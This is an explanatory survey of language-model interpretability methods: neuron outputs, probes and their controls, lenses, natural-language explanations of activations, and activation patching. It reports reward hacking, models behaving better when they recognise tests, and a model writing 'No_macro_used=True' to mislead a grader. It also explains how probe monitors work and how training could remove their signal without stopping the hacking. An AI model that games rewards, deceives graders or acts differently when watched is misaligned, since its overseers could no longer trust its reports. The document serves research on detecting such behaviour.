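Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program, both dated 23 November 2026, examine what neurons write as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. It does so through its negative pole, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

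They interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, which uses derivatives to estimate what a vector does to the model's later output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure can't be compared with Cammarata's 90% either, because he asks how many functions a pole has, while they ask whether a single contribution mixes concepts. For example, a neuron that fires on ten unrelated topics would pass their test if it always promoted the same word.

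They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the rotation argument, because a rotation has to apply to the whole stream at once. A direction can therefore mean the same thing in block 10 and block 20 even though no single coordinate means anything. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

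In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using each neuron's description, top texts and J-lens readings. These neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity search, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

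For the true-or-false study with 1,000 labelled statements, a probe on hidden states is still a better detector than neurons. Neurons are more attractive when there are no labels, or when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours introduced by finetuning. Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

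## Information that is present and information the model uses

A neuron or direction can represent information that no later step of the model's computation uses. Even a researcher who correctly identifies that information can easily mistake it for part of the model's reasoning.

Two coordinates are enough to show the difference. Suppose a tiny model classifies reviews as praise or complaint from a hidden state h = (h₁, h₂). The first coordinate is 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint. The second is 1 for French text and −1 for English. The model computes

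y = 2 · h₁ + 0 · h₂

and answers "praise" when y is positive.

| Review | Hidden state | Output | Output with h₂ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French praise | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| English praise | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| French complaint | (−1, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| English complaint | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 |

A probe on h₂ identifies the language with 100% accuracy. But deleting h₂ changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero.

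A real model uses information to varying degrees. Few of Qwen3-8B's weights are exactly zero, and the residual stream carries every direction on to the unembedding, so removing a direction nearly always shifts some logit slightly. The important measure is how much the removal changes the behaviour under study. Information can also be unused for ordinary reasons, for example because a word's embedding stays in the residual stream after the layers that use it have run.

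Barez and colleagues write that probing studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations. They warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what conclusions these findings justify, and a recent theorem makes that warning more pressing.

### Hidden states determine the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, so this single vector in principle determines the whole prompt.

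The proof takes two prompts, s and s′, and looks at the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make D a real-analytic function, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. D isn't zero everywhere, because weights chosen by hand can separate the two prompts, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making D zero. Each training step moves the weights smoothly and can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so the probability is still zero after training.

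The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It covers plain and mini-batch gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam. It can fail if two vocabulary entries have the same embedding or if the weights are rounded.

It also assumes exact arithmetic. A hidden state of Qwen3-8B in bfloat16 has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and choosing one token out of 151,936 takes about 17.2 bits. Beyond roughly 3,800 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share a hidden state. Nobody is likely to come across such a pair by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two less than one millionth apart.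 In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers the text from the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. It tries vocabulary entries as the first token until the model produces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. Gradients suggest which entries to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds, while trying entries in random order took 65 minutes. With a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens in about nine minutes each. It still works when the hidden states contain small errors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

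Stored hidden states from deeper layers therefore reveal the prompt too, and Nikolaou and colleagues want these states to have the same legal protection as the prompt. Recovering a prompt from the last token's state alone is much harder, and they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that the theorem's conditions hold for GPT-2, so the remaining difficulty for that model is computational. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof would extend the theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities.

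If a hidden state determines the prompt, it also determines everything that can be worked out from the prompt, such as how many times the letter "e" occurs in it. A powerful enough decoder could read all of this from the vector, whether or not the model had ever computed it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. By the same argument, a decoder's success doesn't show that the model computed the property, because the decoder may have done the computation.

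Researchers prefer simple decoders because their success is more informative. If a weighted sum of coordinates is enough to recover a fact, later layers could recover it too, since they also begin with weighted sums. This still doesn't show that later layers use the fact.

### Probes and their controls

A linear probe for the true-or-false study computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means choosing the 4,096 weights in w and the offset b. With only 1,000 statements, such a probe can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even labels assigned by coin flips. Its accuracy on the statements used for fitting is therefore meaningless, and the test has to use new ones.

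Testing a probe on new statements isn't enough if they resemble the ones it was fitted on. A stricter test holds out whole topics, for example by fitting the probe on geography and testing it on chemistry. A text-only baseline, such as a classifier trained on word counts with the same labels, shows how well the wording alone predicts those labels.

Random labels can reveal data leakage and memorisation. If a probe fitted to shuffled labels still beats chance on the test set, something has leaked between the training and test sets, perhaps duplicated statements. To check for memorisation when probing for properties of individual words, such as whether a word is a noun, researchers give each word a fixed random label and test the probe on new occurrences of the same words. The probe can predict these labels only by memorising which label each word has. If it scores 92% on nouns and 88% on the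 random labels, the 92% is only weak evidence that the activations encode grammar.

Suppose the true-or-false probe gave these results, with chance at 50%:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New statements on the same topics | 96% |
| The same, with shuffled labels | 50% |
| Word counts instead of hidden states | 91% |
| New topics | 68% |

The third row suggests that most of the 96% comes from the wording of the dataset, and the last row shows that the probe loses most of its advantage over chance on new topics. Calling the probe a lie detector would be a mistake, though there may be some general signal for truth.

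The French probe in the two-coordinate model would pass every one of these controls, because they test what the probe detects and not what the model uses. To test use, a researcher can remove the probe's direction from the hidden state and run the rest of the model:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) · w

If the answers don't change, the model may not use the direction, or it may encode the same information in another direction. Fitting a new probe to h′ helps distinguish these two cases.

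### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Monitoring a behaviour requires only a signal that accompanies it, while explaining the behaviour requires finding its cause. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that monitor for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

Goodfire ran three large open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. These figures include cases where a model copied a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself, so not every hack was an attack on the grader.

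To find an internal signal, Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples and took the difference between two averages:

d = mean(h with hacking) − mean(h without hacking)

The score for a new token is then d · h. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, this takes about 8,000 operations per token, compared with about 15 billion to run the model. Having a second language model review every transcript takes far more computation. Goodfire points to an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts.

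Goodfire checked what the direction means by looking for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One is about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that the probes catch hacks missed by monitors that read the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data.

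The texts that activate the direction most strongly discuss cheating but are not examples of it. The direction may respond to cheating as a topic, in which case a monitor would also flag an agent that notices a loophole and decides not to use it. The best test would be to try the monitor on runs where an agent does this. A monitor also looks more reliable when it is tested on runs where hacking is common. When hacking is rare, even a detector that is right 95% of the time gives mostly false alarms, as with the neuron descriptions earlier.

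Goodfire's title makes the stronger claim that models "know" they are reward hacking. A signal can accompany hacking without the model using it when deciding to hack. This matters most if a developer penalises the signal during training. In the two-coordinate model, training could set h₂ to zero for every review, which would make the language probe useless without changing any output. Training against a hacking probe could similarly remove the signal without stopping the hacking.

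### What a lens shows

Probes need labels, and they find only what someone has thought to look for. A lens needs no labels because it translates a hidden state into the model's own vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's last two steps early:

q = softmax(U · Norm(h))

Here Norm is the final normalisation, including its gain, and U is the unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining blocks. For "The capital of France is", a researcher can apply the formula to the last token's hidden state at all 37 depths and see where "Paris" becomes the top prediction.

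The logit lens can give poor readings, especially in early layers, because the unembedding is made for the final hidden state. A trained lens first translates the intermediate state:

q = softmax(U · Norm(L · h + b))

Training adjusts the matrix L and the offset b to bring q close to the model's final distribution p, usually by minimising Σ p · log(p/q). Setting L to the identity matrix and b to zero gives the logit lens.

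A trained lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can produce an answer before the model has computed it. For Qwen3-8B, L has 16.8 million numbers, so it could learn to turn a state about France into "Paris" before the model has retrieved the capital. The researcher would then conclude that the model had retrieved the answer earlier than it did.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues presented in July 2026, avoids this training. According to Pettyjohn and colleagues, it decodes how sensitive the model's output is, on average, to small changes at the capture point. Roughly, it replaces L with the average derivative of the final state with respect to h. It therefore comes closer to showing which information the model uses. In the two-coordinate model, the derivative of y with respect to h₂ is zero, so the lens would show nothing about language.

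However, derivatives describe only small changes. If a later layer computes min(h, 1) and h is 3, the derivative is zero, but setting h to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Averaging over contexts can also hide effects that raise a logit in some contexts and lower it in others.

Pettyjohn and colleagues' own framework, OmniLens, reduces the size of trained lenses by learning only a small correction to the identity, L = I + BA (up to a scale factor), where B and A are thin matrices of rank 64. For a width of 4,096, each lens shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 528,000. The 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B then contain about half a billion numbers in total, compared with 32 billion for full matrices.

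With lenses for so many capture points, they could compare where a behaviour is visible with where editing changes it. At each of six kinds of capture point, they counted the toxic words the lenses showed, then subtracted a toxicity direction and measured the effect on the model's text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the lenses showed the least toxicity in MLP outputs, but editing those outputs reduced the toxicity of the text the most. Editing MLP inputs, where the lenses showed a lot of toxicity, made the text more toxic.

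The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. With only six kinds of capture point, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 40% of the time, so this is no evidence that places where information is visible are generally bad places to intervene. It does support the narrower conclusion that the places where information is most visible need not be the best places to intervene. Lens readings were a useful guide in another experiment, in which Pettyjohn and colleagues added a vector to the 70-billion-parameter model's residual stream to help it answer questions that combine several facts. Adding the vector at the layer their lens selected gave 82% of the best achievable improvement, compared with 66% at the last layer.

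### Explanations in plain English

A lens can only list words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. It uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes an explanation. The reconstructor receives only that explanation and tries to reproduce h.

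Both start by training on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations from which the reconstructor can recover h accurately. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

1 − mean‖h − ĥ‖² / mean‖h − h̄‖²

so guessing the average every time gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The score was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

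Text can score well even if it is false or makes no sense to a person, because the two models could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers also tested whether editing the explanation of an activation could change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation and added the difference to the residual stream. The model switched to a rhyme about a mouse or a house about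 half the time. Directly replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The most convincing check came from outside the method, in the model's training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This suggested that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies, and the researchers later found training data with this fault.

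Individual claims in the explanations are much less reliable. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

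The training objective helps to explain this. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty may hardly affect the reconstruction, so training does little to discourage it. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that isn't in the activation. Researchers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

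Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested claims about evaluation awareness indirectly. They read explanations at 50 random tokens of each reply and counted a transcript as aware if any of them suggested that the model suspected a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. The rate fell or stayed the same when Claude rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, as expected if it tracked real suspicion. But on a test that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The 50 tokens mostly missed the relevant passage, and even explanations at the tokens next to it gave no sign of awareness. Finding no awareness with this method is therefore weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

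Even an accurate explanation would describe what an activation contains, whether or not the model uses it. The reconstructor has to reproduce the unused parts of h along with the used ones, so a perfect explanation of the two-coordinate model would mention the language of the review. Showing that the model uses a piece of information requires changing that information and checking whether the output changes.

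### Activation patching

Activation patching tests use by copying an activation from one run into another. Suppose a researcher wants to know where Qwen3-8B brings in the information that leads to "Paris":

1. Run the clean prompt, "The capital of France is", and save its activations.
2. Run a comparison prompt with the same number of tokens, "The capital of Italy is".
3. Run the comparison prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at the last token, with the saved one.
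4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If m is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect is

E = (m_patched − m_comparison) / (m_clean − m_comparison)

If m is 6 in the clean run, −5 in the comparison run and 3.8 after the patch, then E = 8.8/11 = 0.8, so this activation restores 80% of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change m. Replacing the hidden states of all tokens at one depth always gives 1, as in the earlier test with the French and Italian prompts, so only smaller patches help identify which activations matter. In the two-coordinate model, patching h₂ gives 0, despite the perfect probe.

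Patching is the most direct of these methods, but it can mislead. A patched run combines activations that may never occur together, and the later layers can respond to the combination in ways they never would in normal use. Suppose another small model has coordinates a and b and output y = b, where a is 1 for French and −1 for English, and b is always 0. The language doesn't affect the output, because only a varies with language and the output depends only on b. Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a French run into an English one changes the English state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output jumps from 0 to 1. It looks as if the model uses the language, but the state (0, 1) never occurs on real text. Patching a and b separately would expose the error. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it's much harder to know which parts to patch separately.

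Replacing activations with zeros is even riskier. In the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, a researcher who only zeroed the massive activations would have wrongly concluded that they carry information about the prompt.

Backup components cause the opposite mistake. If two heads both supply "France" and the model needs only one, the output behaves like max(a, b), where a and b are the heads' contributions, both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the comparison run. Copying the clean a into the comparison run restores the output completely. Copying the comparison value of a into the clean run changes nothing, because b is still 1. The first experiment shows that a is sufficient and the second that it isn't necessary, so a researcher who runs only the second could wrongly dismiss a. In some models, later layers also compensate for a component that the experiment has disabled. *A Pragmatic Vision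 for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind interpretability team, December 2025) cites this self-repair as a reason why interventions don't give clean information.

The result also depends on the comparison prompt. Comparing France with Italy shows where the model distinguishes the two countries, but patching the activations at "capital" can't have an effect because they are identical in both runs. A comparison with "The currency of France is" would show the effect of those activations and hide the effect of the ones for the country. Each comparison therefore identifies the components that matter for one contrast, and researchers should try several before claiming to know how the model recalls capitals.

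Patching also becomes slow on long texts. Testing all 72 attention and MLP outputs at each of five tokens takes 360 short runs. Doing the same for a 10,000-token transcript takes 720,000 runs. At the 30,000 tokens per second assumed earlier, those runs would take nearly three days on one H100 if no cached work is reused.

### Long agentic behaviour

By the time of that post, Google DeepMind's team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to more practical goals. One of its reasons was that most interpretability techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

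In a companion post, Google DeepMind illustrates the difficulty with a maths problem. The model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach, writes "Wait" and checks its work. It then tries something else for 40 sentences, gets the answer, checks it and repeats it. The computation that produced the final answer probably just copied it from earlier in the text, so patching that computation explains little. The important step might have been the word "Wait", the discovery of the mistake or the choice of the new approach.

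Treating the whole text as one computation doesn't solve the problem. A model with 50 blocks can perform about 100 steps in sequence for one token but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens, which allows much more complicated algorithms. The model also chooses each token partly at random, so researchers can't take ordinary derivatives from one token to the next. If a researcher edits a sentence and keeps the rest, the later text may no longer fit, but if the model writes the rest again, it may reach its answer in a completely different way.

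The team was more optimistic about simple tools, and its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team acknowledges that this kind of intervention can have side effects, so some of the 8% might come from the edit rather than the model's normal behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test.

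Results since then fit the optimistic part of this assessment. Goodfire's monitors work on long agentic runs of some of the largest open-weight models, and the team had recommended probes that need little compute, among other tools. Anthropic's explanations have also been useful on agentic tasks. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in its code, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". Its visible text didn't comment on this, but the explanations described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

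Explaining how bad behaviour came about is harder than detecting it or suggesting a reason for it, and the team's assessment of that harder problem still holds. Each explanation from Anthropic's method is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and someone has to choose which tokens to explain. Neither method traces how thousands of tokens of reasoning led to a particular decision.

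One way to choose where to patch is to start with the text. The companion post describes having the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 85%, for example, that sentence mattered. This method needs no activations, and it can reduce a long transcript to a few sentences short enough to study with patching.
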